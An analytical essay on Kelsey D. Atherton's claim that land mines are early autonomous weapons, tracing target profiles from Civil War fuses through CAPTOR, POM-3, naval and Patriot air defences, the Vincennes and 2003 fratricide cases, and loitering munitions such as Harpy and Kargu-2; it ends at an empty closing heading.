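# Kelsey D. Atherton on land mines and the long history of autonomous weapons

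## Atherton's argument and the land mine

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, but have not agreed on a definition. Campaigners call them "killer robots", and much of the debate concerns machines that armies may use in the future. Kelsey D. Atherton, a journalist who covers military technology, argues that weapons that kill without a human choosing the target already exist, and gives the land mine as the example. If Atherton is right, more than 150 years of experience with mines bears directly on the debate about robots, rather than offering only a loose analogy.

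Atherton began covering defence technology for Popular Science in February 2013 and was a staff writer there until September 2017, according to Popular Science. Atherton also spent two years at C4ISRNET, a trade outlet for military communications and sensors, and has written for The New York Times, Slate and Scientific American. Atherton has written three short Popular Science articles about autonomous weapons and given an interview on the subject, New Lines' *The Wars Over the Horizon*. The Popular Science biography also lists the New York Times article "Are Killer Robots the Future of War? Parsing the Facts on Autonomous Weapons" among Atherton's notable works.

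### The claim

Atherton made the case most fully in a 2013 Popular Science article, *UN Expert Worries About Killer Robots, Ignores The Ones That Already Exist*. The expert was Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. A day earlier, Heyns had asked the Human Rights Council for a halt to the development of lethal autonomous robots, arguing that life-and-death decisions in war may require compassion and intuition. Atherton replied that killer robots already existed in the form of land mines, "the least compassionate machines we could imagine". Engineers build a mine to kill when certain conditions are met, Atherton argued, and a killer robot would work on the same principle.

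Atherton then contrasted robots with mines. A robot might be programmed with the laws of war, use cameras to tell an armed fighter from an unarmed civilian, or fire at guns and spare the people holding them. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, or a small soldier from a large child or an animal, and is hard to switch off. Atherton concluded that robots would at worst be as indiscriminate as mines and would probably be far more sophisticated, so lawmakers should adapt the law once the technology exists rather than ban it out of fear.

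The comparison with mines is not enough to support that conclusion, because accepting that mines are autonomous weapons leaves the question of regulation open. Neil Davison, a scientific adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from nearly the same premise in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* but reaches the opposite conclusion. He calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", points to the harm they have done to civilians, and asks for a new treaty.

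Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* opens with a shorter version of the claim. Atherton writes that whether lethal robots exist is as much a matter of definition as anything else. Land mines go off when a human steps on them, which makes them autonomous and lethal, "though no one really thinks of them as killer robots". The article is undated, but it discusses the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine in the summer of 2014, so Atherton wrote it after that, and more than a year after the reply to Heyns. A new survey of autonomy in existing weapons by Heather Roff of Arizona State University prompted the article, and the rest of it discusses that survey.

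The later, shorter claim that land mines are autonomous and lethal is easier to defend than the 2013 claim that they are killer robots, which fails on a standard definition of "robot". In *Retro Robots on the Battlefield*, Daniel H. Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, defines a robot in the usual way, as a machine that senses its surroundings, thinks about a decision and then carries it out. Wilson says land mines are not robots, because a simple trigger condition does not amount to thinking. But he allows that they "may be considered autonomous weapons", since they need no help after someone has put them in place.

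In the later article, Atherton turns from the mine to the homing missile, which steers itself to a target after a human has chosen the target and launched the missile. Atherton dates the homing missile to the 1960s, but homing weapons are older. Paul Scharre, who helped shape US policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, writes in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that they have been widely used since the Second World War. He also explains why they are a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than mines are. A pilot who fires a homing missile has already decided which aircraft, or group of aircraft, to attack, but nobody decides who will step on a mine.

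### How a mine works

The clearest account of how the disputed weapons work is *Target profiles* (2020), which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. Moyes reduces them to one sequence. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a mechanism checks the data against a set of conditions, and if the conditions hold, the weapon applies force without a human looking at what the sensor has picked up. Moyes calls the set of conditions a target profile. In practice, it is a pattern of sensor data, such as a weight, a heat shape or a radar signal, that stands in for the target.

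Someone using a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and strikes there. The user of a mine instead specifies a kind of thing to be hit, and the mine explodes when something that fits the description turns up.

The fuse that the Confederate general Gabriel Rains invented in the American Civil War carried out the whole sequence with a few parts. It turned an artillery shell into a mine that went off under just seven pounds of pressure, according to The Nation's *Cambodia Is Teaching the World How to Clear Land Mines*. Rains had been experimenting with mines, then known as "torpedoes", since 1839, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Explosives Advanced by Gabriel Rains during the Civil War* (2016).

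When a soldier buries such a shell in a road, the last human decisions about the attack are where to put it and which fuse to fit, which determines what triggers it. The fuse then acts as both sensor and rule. It detects a load and, if the load is more than about seven pounds, sets off the explosion, which is the action. The person who steps on the spot hours or years later determines both when the strike happens and whom it hits. As Davison puts it, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

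The rule is crude because weight is a poor stand-in for "enemy soldier". Seven pounds is a little over three kilograms, and any child old enough to walk weighs more. Moyes compares a modern anti-personnel mine, which might have a spring that compresses under more than 10 kilograms, with an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms. Fewer things press that hard on the ground, so the anti-vehicle mine has the narrower profile. But both mines can also be set off by things their users don't want to hit, and Moyes treats managing that gap as one of the main problems with every weapon of this type. A weight threshold can also help deminers. The Nation describes African giant pouched rats that sniff out explosives in Cambodian minefields and, at under three pounds each, are too light to set off the mines.

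Besides pressure triggers, Confederate troops at Yorktown, Virginia, used hidden strings and wires that ran from buried shells to innocent-looking objects such as work tools, so that moving the object fired the shell, according to HistoryNet. Many officers on both sides considered such devices an improper form of warfare, the North Carolina department notes, though Rains defended them. Union commanders sometimes forced Confederate prisoners to march ahead of their own men to clear the way.

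A mine can strike long after a person decides to lay it. A 750-kilometre mine belt from the fighting of the 1980s runs along Cambodia's border with Thailand. When The Nation's reporter visited the country in 2023, a farmer looking for mushrooms near that border had just lost a foot to a mine. Cambodia's mine authority counted 65,028 casualties from mines, cluster bomblets and other exploding ordnance between January 1979 and July 2023.

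### From a weight to a stored signature

Engineers have since kept the sequence but made the rule longer. An early example is the US Navy's Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". Wilson dates the concept to 1960 and common use to 1979. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water as a barrier against submarines. According to Military Periscope, a weapons reference service, the container held a threat analyser, a library of acoustic signatures, an anchor and a Mk 46 torpedo.

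The anchor held the container at a preset depth, where it could stay for months. A passive sonar, which picks up sound without sending any out, detected passing vessels. The analyser compared each vessel's sound with the signatures in its library, and it had enough computing power to tell a surface ship from a submarine, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*. The mine did not react to surface ships. If a submarine passed close enough, the container released the torpedo, which followed the sound to the hull. Unlike the Rains fuse, CAPTOR could distinguish one class of object from another, and its weapon travelled to the target.

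Russia's POM-3 does roughly the first of these on land. *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* (Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones, 2022) traces the mine from its unveiling in 2015 to photographs from Kharkiv Oblast in March 2022. The mine drops by parachute, and a seismic sensor embeds itself in the ground. The sensor records nearby vibrations, and the electronics compare them with stored signatures to detect human footsteps. The mine fires only if the vibrations are similar enough to the right signatures and are strong and growing stronger, which indicates that someone is approaching. A person can set it off without touching it. A charge then throws the warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it bursts into about 1,850 fragments. The mine disarms itself after a variable period.

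Some claims about this mine go further, including that artificial intelligence lets it recognise friendly soldiers. F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent support for that, and they judge it implausible, given what is public about the sensors, that the mine can tell soldiers from civilians. The Nation reports that technology experts dismiss as impossible the Russian claim that it distinguishes friendly from enemy footsteps. The evidence supports only that the mine can distinguish people on foot from other sources of vibration. That makes it more selective than a pressure plate, but a farmer walking home could still set it off.

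The networked mines now under development on NATO's eastern edge add a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Mesh networked “smart mines” under development by Poland, Estonia, Ukraine*, the Polish company MBF Group and an Estonian partner, with Ukrainian support, are building anti-personnel mines that have seismic and acoustic sensors and communicate with one another and with operators over an encrypted network. Prototypes have reportedly worked in real-world conditions. When someone enters the field, operators may be able to receive an alert, send a drone to look, and detonate a mine remotely. They can also set the mines to operate autonomously.

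With this design, the same weapon can be remote-controlled one day and autonomous the next, depending on a setting. When a person checks the drone's picture and fires, there is a human in the loop, meaning that somebody approves each attack. In autonomous mode, the mine works as Rains's did, but with better sensors. Cost and jamming will affect which mode armies use. The Ukrainian firm Zmiyar, which has developed similar technology, charges about $3,500 for a base station and three fuses and about $300 for each additional fuse, while an ordinary mine can cost under $100. The enemy can also jam a radio link, so an army that expects to lose the link has a reason to prefer mines that can fire without it.

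### Automated or autonomous?

Many specialists would accept all of this history and still deny that a land mine is an autonomous weapon, because they think a simple trigger can sense something but can't make a decision. Frank Sauer writes in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024) that an anti-personnel mine with a tripwire is either off or on, and that it cannot discriminate between targets because it does not select them. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025), from TRENDS Research & Advisory, defines automation as the predictable execution of fixed instructions, and autonomy as a system's ability to perceive, understand and decide with little or no human input. It classifies land mines as "fully automated".

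Scharre also makes a practical case for leaving mines out, arguing that they are extremely simple and therefore predictable, and that their location is known because a person puts them in place. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also excludes mines, according to the text posted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023).

The ICRC takes the opposite position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one in which, after activation, sensor data and a generalised target profile trigger the use of force. The technology can be rudimentary and need not involve AI. Mines meet this definition, and the ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The ICRC also rejects the idea that any weapon makes decisions, since a human always decides to launch the attack. This weakens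 the objection that a mine decides nothing, because if no weapon decides in the relevant sense, the lack of a decision cannot distinguish mines from other autonomous weapons.

Much of the disagreement arises because "autonomy" has several meanings. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Paul Scharre and Horowitz (2015) separate three of them: how much control a human keeps over the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. No human controls a mine once it is active, and its task is about the most serious there is, but it is about as complex as a toaster, the comparison Scharre and Horowitz use. People call mines autonomous when they focus on control, and automated (or "automatic", Scharre and Horowitz's term for the simplest devices) when they focus on complexity. Scharre and Horowitz concede that there are no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated"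 and "autonomous". The TRENDS analysis uses the terms inconsistently. Its introduction gives anti-personnel mines as examples of autonomous weapons already in use, but some paragraphs later it classes land mines as automated.

Atherton covered the Scharre and Horowitz paper in Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* and concluded from it that autonomy is a matter of degree. That fits the land mine argument well, as long as the argument is only that mines are at the low end of the scale of autonomy.

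The POM-3 is a useful test because it is clearly a mine but has more than a simple trigger. On Sauer's account, it should count as having some autonomy. Sauer attributes a "crude" form of autonomy to anti-tank mines that have sensors and a feedback mechanism for selecting targets, and gives the German PARM mine as an example. PARM's sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road. A car can cross it safely, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to fire a warhead into the tank's side. Sauer says selection and engagement "happen in the mine". A POM-3 compares a pattern with a stored catalogue and checks whether the signal is growing, which involves at least as much selection as PARM's cable does.

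Under the TRENDS definition, the POM-3 is automated rather than autonomous, since nothing in the evidence suggests that it understands anything or alters its own rule. Yet the same paper calls the Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that seeks out radars, fully autonomous, and Scharre describes the Harpy as attacking any radar that meets its programmed criteria. Both weapons respond to a preset target profile, so a definition that counts only the Harpy as autonomous must rest on something besides whether a weapon follows fixed rules.

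Scharre's reasons for not counting mines as autonomous weapons apply only partly to the POM-3. The Zemledeliye vehicle fires the mines by rocket to a distance of 5 to 15 kilometres, and F. and Jenzen-Jones estimate that a full load scatters 600 of them. Russian state sources say that the vehicle maps the field automatically, but that gives less assurance of where the mines are than a soldier's memory of where he dug. It is also harder to predict what will set off a POM-3 than a spring-triggered mine, because only someone who knows its catalogue can say which vibrations will match. But the POM-3 explodes where it lies. It lacks the greater freedom of manoeuvre that leads Scharre to make an exception for encapsulated torpedo mines such as CAPTOR, which he says are in effect selecting and engaging targets on their own.

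The objection therefore holds better against some mines than others, and it is weaker than it looks even against a pressure mine. If a cable that reacts to a tank but not a car selects by pressure, then a spring that reacts to a child but not a rat also selects by pressure, though far more coarsely. Moyes makes a similar point about tripwires, whose profile is the pulling force on the fuse. The difference between PARM and a pressure mine matters a great deal to civilians, but it is a difference in how closely the profile fits the intended target.

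Atherton does not specify what "select" means in either of the two articles on mines. Roff complained in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves this open, asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" If selecting means reacting to whatever meets a preset condition, the Rains fuse qualifies and autonomous weapons go back to the 1860s. If it means picking one object out of several and rejecting the others, CAPTOR qualifies and the POM-3 is a borderline case, but the mine Atherton describes does not qualify, because it goes off under anyone's foot.

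The argument also needs cases other than stationary mines. The person who buries a mine knows where it will go off, but not when or who will set it off. Someone who uses a weapon that moves, or that must sort many fast objects within seconds, knows even less, and the history of the land mine alone cannot show how soldiers have coped with that.

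## Automated air and missile defences: Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a case much like Atherton's but uses missile defences instead of mines. Its examples include Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which have been in service for decades. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Atherton has written about Patriot, but the evidence on Phalanx and Aegis comes from other sources.

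### Why fast missiles led to automation

Engineers automated these weapons because people are too slow to stop incoming missiles themselves. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) write that close-in weapon systems detect and engage targets at a range of around 15 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 50 seconds. At twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, it takes 22 seconds. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, a person handling them one at a time has five and a half seconds for each.

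The weapon uses some of that time to react. Britain's Rapier takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The faster missile would fly another four kilometres in those six seconds. Tanks have even less time. A tank protection system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away, so the designers of all 17 such systems in the survey did not require human approval.

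The first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, dates from the Second World War. Navies became more worried in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, speaking in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, said Aegis began when the US Navy recognised that its older weapons could not handle many anti-ship missiles attacking almost simultaneously.

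### What the operator can approve or stop

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence. The US Navy first installed it on USS Coral Sea in 1980. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the steps that the gun performs automatically, from search to cease-fire. After the radar detects an object, a computer makes three checks, which SIPRI describes: whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two limits, which the crew can adjust. It tracks such an object, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target, and ceases fire. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous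 fire.

The target profile here is a kind of movement. Few close-in guns carry equipment to identify friendly aircraft, so a friendly pilot who flew straight at the ship at the wrong speed could also fit the profile.

Sources disagree about how much the crew does. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes that an operator normally identifies the targets and fires, and switches to automatic mode only when there are too many targets to handle. In that mode, an override switch can stop the gun. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns usually run with a human "on the loop", where the weapon fires by itself while a supervisor watches and can abort. It says there is too little information on rules of engagement for a detailed comparison.

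Aegis coordinates a whole ship's radar and weapons. According to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file, the radar can track more than 100 targets while also searching and guiding missiles. According to SIPRI, crews use the fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. In both, the operator can still abort a missile in flight. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, a system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned this from one of the contractor's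 engineers. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Its automatic mode also gives the operator few points at which to influence an engagement.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes, a warship equipped with Aegis, was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar, the ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

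Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing and, SIPRI reports, transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces part of the mistake to the display, which gave altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. During combat, operators had to work this out in their heads or on a scratch pad by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

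The software may have made things worse. In Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have been told, correctly, that the Navy aircraft was descending. Alternatively, the crew may have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

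The official investigation and the congressional hearings mainly blamed human error, citing stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence that does not fit. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. No one has measured how much each factor contributed, but the radar was not at fault, the display made a misreading easy, and the renumbering remains a possible cause. The crew, not the weapon, chose the target and decided to fire, so the Vincennes case is evidence against treating human approval as a reliable safeguard.

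### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified targets, and its crews trusted it. The Army had sent Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. But in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Atherton cites a Defense Science Board task force that reported only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

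On 22 March, by Atherton's account (Ding gives the 23rd), a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both people on board the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, either on the jet or at the battery. Ding adds that operational testing had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training.

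Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. No one was hurt. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Accounts of the F/A-18's loss differ on whether a person decided to fire. Atherton, relying on a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), writes that Patriot recommended firing and that the operator approved without checking independently. In Hawley's account, after the Tornado was lost, commanders left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the first available one fired automatically. With no ballistic missile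 to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley's version is more detailed, and he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance. If he is right, nobody knowingly approved the shot. In both accounts, the system first misclassified the target, and the crews then erred by believing the classification or forgetting which mode the system was in. Hawley attributes much of the crews' error to the Army, which had taught them to trust the system and trained them in rote drills. Compared with the Vincennes, a poor display seems to have mattered less and missing information more.

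The Army has since restricted the automatic mode. According to the manual that Atherton cites, operators must engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. They may choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use the automatic one. The Tornado was misclassified as a type of target that crews still usually engage automatically, although Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot.

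### Homing and Flight MH17

Atherton's other air defence example is the homing missile, fired from a Buk launcher, that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Atherton suggested in Popular Science that the person responsible might have misread the launcher's radar and mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Separatists had shot down several of these transports that summer. Atherton wrote that the Buk's homing system is good at finding aeroplanes but less good at telling large transports from airliners.

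In November 2022, a Dutch court found that the missile had come from separatist-held territory and convicted three men of murder in absentia. None of them belonged to the crew that fired it, so what the crew saw on the radar still has to be inferred. If Atherton's suggestion is right, a person chose the wrong aircraft and the missile homed in on it. MH17 would then be weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, though it would be good evidence that a self-guiding missile cannot correct a bad choice of target.

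Heather Roff's survey, which prompted Atherton's article, attempted to replace such single examples with a count. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff collected public data on 284 deployed weapon systems from major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She recorded which of about 20 capabilities each system had, such as homing, navigation and target identification, and combined the results into three indices: self-mobility (moving by itself), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had self-determination.

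That supports Atherton's claim that much of the technology is already in use. But a list of capabilities does not show how soldiers use them. Patriot has the same capabilities whether its operator must approve a shot or only has the chance to stop it.

### Atherton on machine error

Atherton's Brookings commentary treats the Tornado case as a guide to how military AI will fail. Atherton argues that automation may reduce familiar human mistakes but introduces new ones, which can combine with other failures in ways that are hard to predict. Automation was probably enough to cause the Tornado deaths, but working communications or identification equipment might have prevented them. Atherton therefore wants militaries to plan for error by testing systems, deliberately trying to make them fail, and developing better ways to classify failures.

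The commentary also adopts a proposal from Larry Lewis of CNA that machines should bear more of the risk. An uncrewed system can wait, or move closer for a better look, because losing it costs no lives. The proposal makes sense for a drone, but it helps much less with a gun protecting a crewed ship from a missile 22 seconds away.

People also make many such mistakes without automation. CNA (2018) put friendly fire at 17 percent of US casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, and concluded that requiring a human to approve each shot would not eliminate the risk to civilians. The difference may lie in accountability. The New Lines page for Atherton's interview includes the remark that it is "very hard to court-martial an algorithm", though it is unclear from the page whether Atherton or the interviewer said this. The Patriot cases suggest that the people around the algorithm are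 also hard to hold accountable. Horowitz notes that no one was held personally accountable for a system malfunction in a 2003 Patriot shootdown. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Are these systems a fair precedent?

Many participants in the debate would set all of these cases aside. Sauer, in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, treats defensive systems such as Phalanx as precursors that are not the debate's main concern. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, suggested in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome were acceptable. According to Bode and Watts, it reasoned that such systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human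 to override them.

This argument works well for Phalanx. Few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, so speed and direction identify a threat far better than seven pounds of pressure on a land mine identifies a soldier. A weapon that targeted people would need a similarly simple measurement to distinguish fighters from civilians, and none exists.

Patriot fits the description less well because it covers a wide area through which crewed friendly aircraft also fly. Even close-in guns can engage more than munitions. The Navy's current version of Phalanx can fire on helicopters and small boats, and the Russian exporter of the AK-630M-2 advertises the gun for use against exposed troops on shore.

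Supervision is also weaker in practice than it sounds. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, operators who are supposed to approve each attack may get only a brief chance to veto it. Hawley adds that people are bad at monitoring a reliable machine for rare failures. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bode and Watts also conclude that decades of such practice have made a minimal human role seem normal. However, their detailed cases are all disasters, so they show how supervision breaks down but not how often it does.

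A few manufacturers have adapted the same design for use against people. SIPRI describes robotic sentry guns as resembling close-in weapon systems, but with smaller rounds and usually human targets. The South Korean company DODAAM completed one, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. It can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, but it relies mainly on heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step without an operator, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. According to DODAAM, every customer at the time of SIPRI's survey had chosen that mode.

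## Loitering munitions as airborne mines

A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that stays in the air over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Atherton gives the fullest account of their origins in a 2021 Brookings commentary, *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Atherton sees them as a "bridge" between today's precision-guided weapons, which people largely control, and later ones that will need much less human involvement. The commentary also applies the land mine argument to a weapon that moves while it waits for a target.

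### A mine that hunts radars

Atherton's history begins with jet aircraft, which flew too high and fast for the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War. Surface-to-air missiles with radar were a cheaper way to stop them than sending up other jets, and the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to these missiles in Vietnam alone. American crews responded with "Wild Weasel" missions, in which a lead aircraft drew a missile battery's attention so that others could target it, then manoeuvred to avoid the missiles. Loitering munitions, which date from the 1980s, both search for targets and attack them without risking a pilot on board.

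The best-known early example is the Israeli Harpy. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the ICRC, reprints a 2021 Verge article in which James Vincent explains how it works. Troops fire Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it scans for signals from air defence radars and drops onto any radar it finds. It needs to wait because crews often switch their radars off, since transmitting gives away their position.

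Atherton calls such weapons "a kind of airborne mine". In both cases, someone places an explosive in an environment, where it responds to characteristics that its sensors can detect. Harpy's target profile is a radar signal, while a simple mine's is a weight. Atherton also gives the main limit of the comparison, which is that a mine can stay in the ground for decades, while a loitering munition lasts only as long as its flight. Some models, however, can land without exploding and fly again after refuelling.

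### Why a longer search matters

Atherton compares Harpy with HARM, a homing missile that also attacks air defence sites, to show what difference waiting makes. HARM has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and can travel about 55 miles. Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles. It therefore has about 33 times as long to find a target, though it covers only five or six times the distance. The figures imply average speeds of about 730 miles an hour for HARM and 120 for Harpy.

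The extra time matters because the launcher's information goes out of date. Suppose a crew detects a radar on a truck, and the truck drives away at 30 miles an hour just as they fire. It can be at most 2.25 miles away after 4.5 minutes, but 75 miles away after 2.5 hours. The area it might be in grows with the square of that distance, so the longer flight makes that area about 1,100 times as large. Meanwhile, a different radar may switch on, or civilians may gather near one. Harpy's user therefore has to be right about every radar that might match the profile, anywhere in the search area, for the whole flight, while someone who fires HARM at a known radar has to be right only about that radar for a few minutes.

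Vincent says Harpy can stay up for up to nine hours, which would be 120 times HARM's flight time. He may be describing a different version.

A minelayer knows where an attack will happen but not when, whereas Harpy's user knows that any attack will come within hours but has only a rough idea of where. Harpy is therefore much less likely than a mine to kill a farmer 40 years after a war, but unlike a mine, it can fly to the next valley and attack something there. Atherton's comparison holds on the point that matters most for the debate about autonomy, because users of both weapons choose a kind of target but not the particular one.

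### From radars to people

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions to destroy Armenia's older air defences and could then attack tanks and other heavy equipment at relatively little risk. Atherton treats this as a case of military hardware destroying military hardware, but writes that a flying weapon that hunts people raises "a profound question of responsibility and the laws of war".

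Many manufacturers now offer weapons for that purpose. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. In a later article, they report that 14 of the 24 have target profiles for people and that manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Current anti-personnel models can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle of 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,900 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Luxembourg.

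A weapon that targets people also needs a different kind of sensor. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Vincent that radar-seeking weapons are unlikely to mistake a child for a target, because children do not carry powerful radars. But image recognition software might classify the child as a soldier. Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel made a vision system draw a radically different conclusion. He said it was an open question how often such errors happen in real use.

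Kallenborn's point weakens the idea that a weapon's safety record against radars can carry over to people. Few civilians own anything that transmits like a missile battery, so Harpy's target profile excludes nearly all of them without requiring judgement, but no comparable signal distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Image recognition has improved since Kallenborn spoke in 2021, but it still relies on inference from appearance, whereas a radar receiver can measure a signal directly. Even correctly identifying a soldier may not be enough to justify an attack, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

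Atherton makes a similar point with the land mine. A pressure mine cannot tell an armed soldier from a farmer, and Atherton argues that an algorithm that turns sensor data into attacks may likewise harm the wrong target. Atherton had used the mine in the 2013 reply to Heyns as a reason to fear robots less, but by 2021 was using it to warn about how they might fail.

The two failures are less alike than Atherton suggests. Unlike a weight, a picture may show a rifle or a uniform, so an algorithm can often be right. But the mine's failure is predictable, so an army can fence the field or warn people away. It is much harder to predict which picture an algorithm will misread. Atherton cites researchers at the security company McAfee who made a self-driving Tesla accelerate to 85 miles an hour by putting a little tape on a 35-mile-an-hour road sign.

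Atherton describes sources of error besides misread pictures. A camera can falter in unusual weather, and the program that guides the weapon can misjudge the distance to the correct target.

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case of a loitering munition that may have attacked people autonomously occurred in the Libyan civil war. In March 2020, forces loyal to the UN-backed government in Tripoli launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were set up to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

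The passage, which Rešlová reprints, describes a capability but does not establish that anyone used it. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had attacked without a link, or that one had killed anyone. Atherton writes that the attack on the convoy caused significant casualties, but the panel used that phrase about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

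STM, which makes the Kargu-2, responded to the panel's report by saying that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. But as Bode and Watts note, STM had earlier advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the weapons had used machine learning in the attack, while McDonald accepted only that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously. Inspecting the weapon from outside would reveal little about which mode was used, because the Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, as Kallenborn observed. Atherton concludes that it is hard to say definitively whether a robot made the decision to kill.

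### Who approves the strike?

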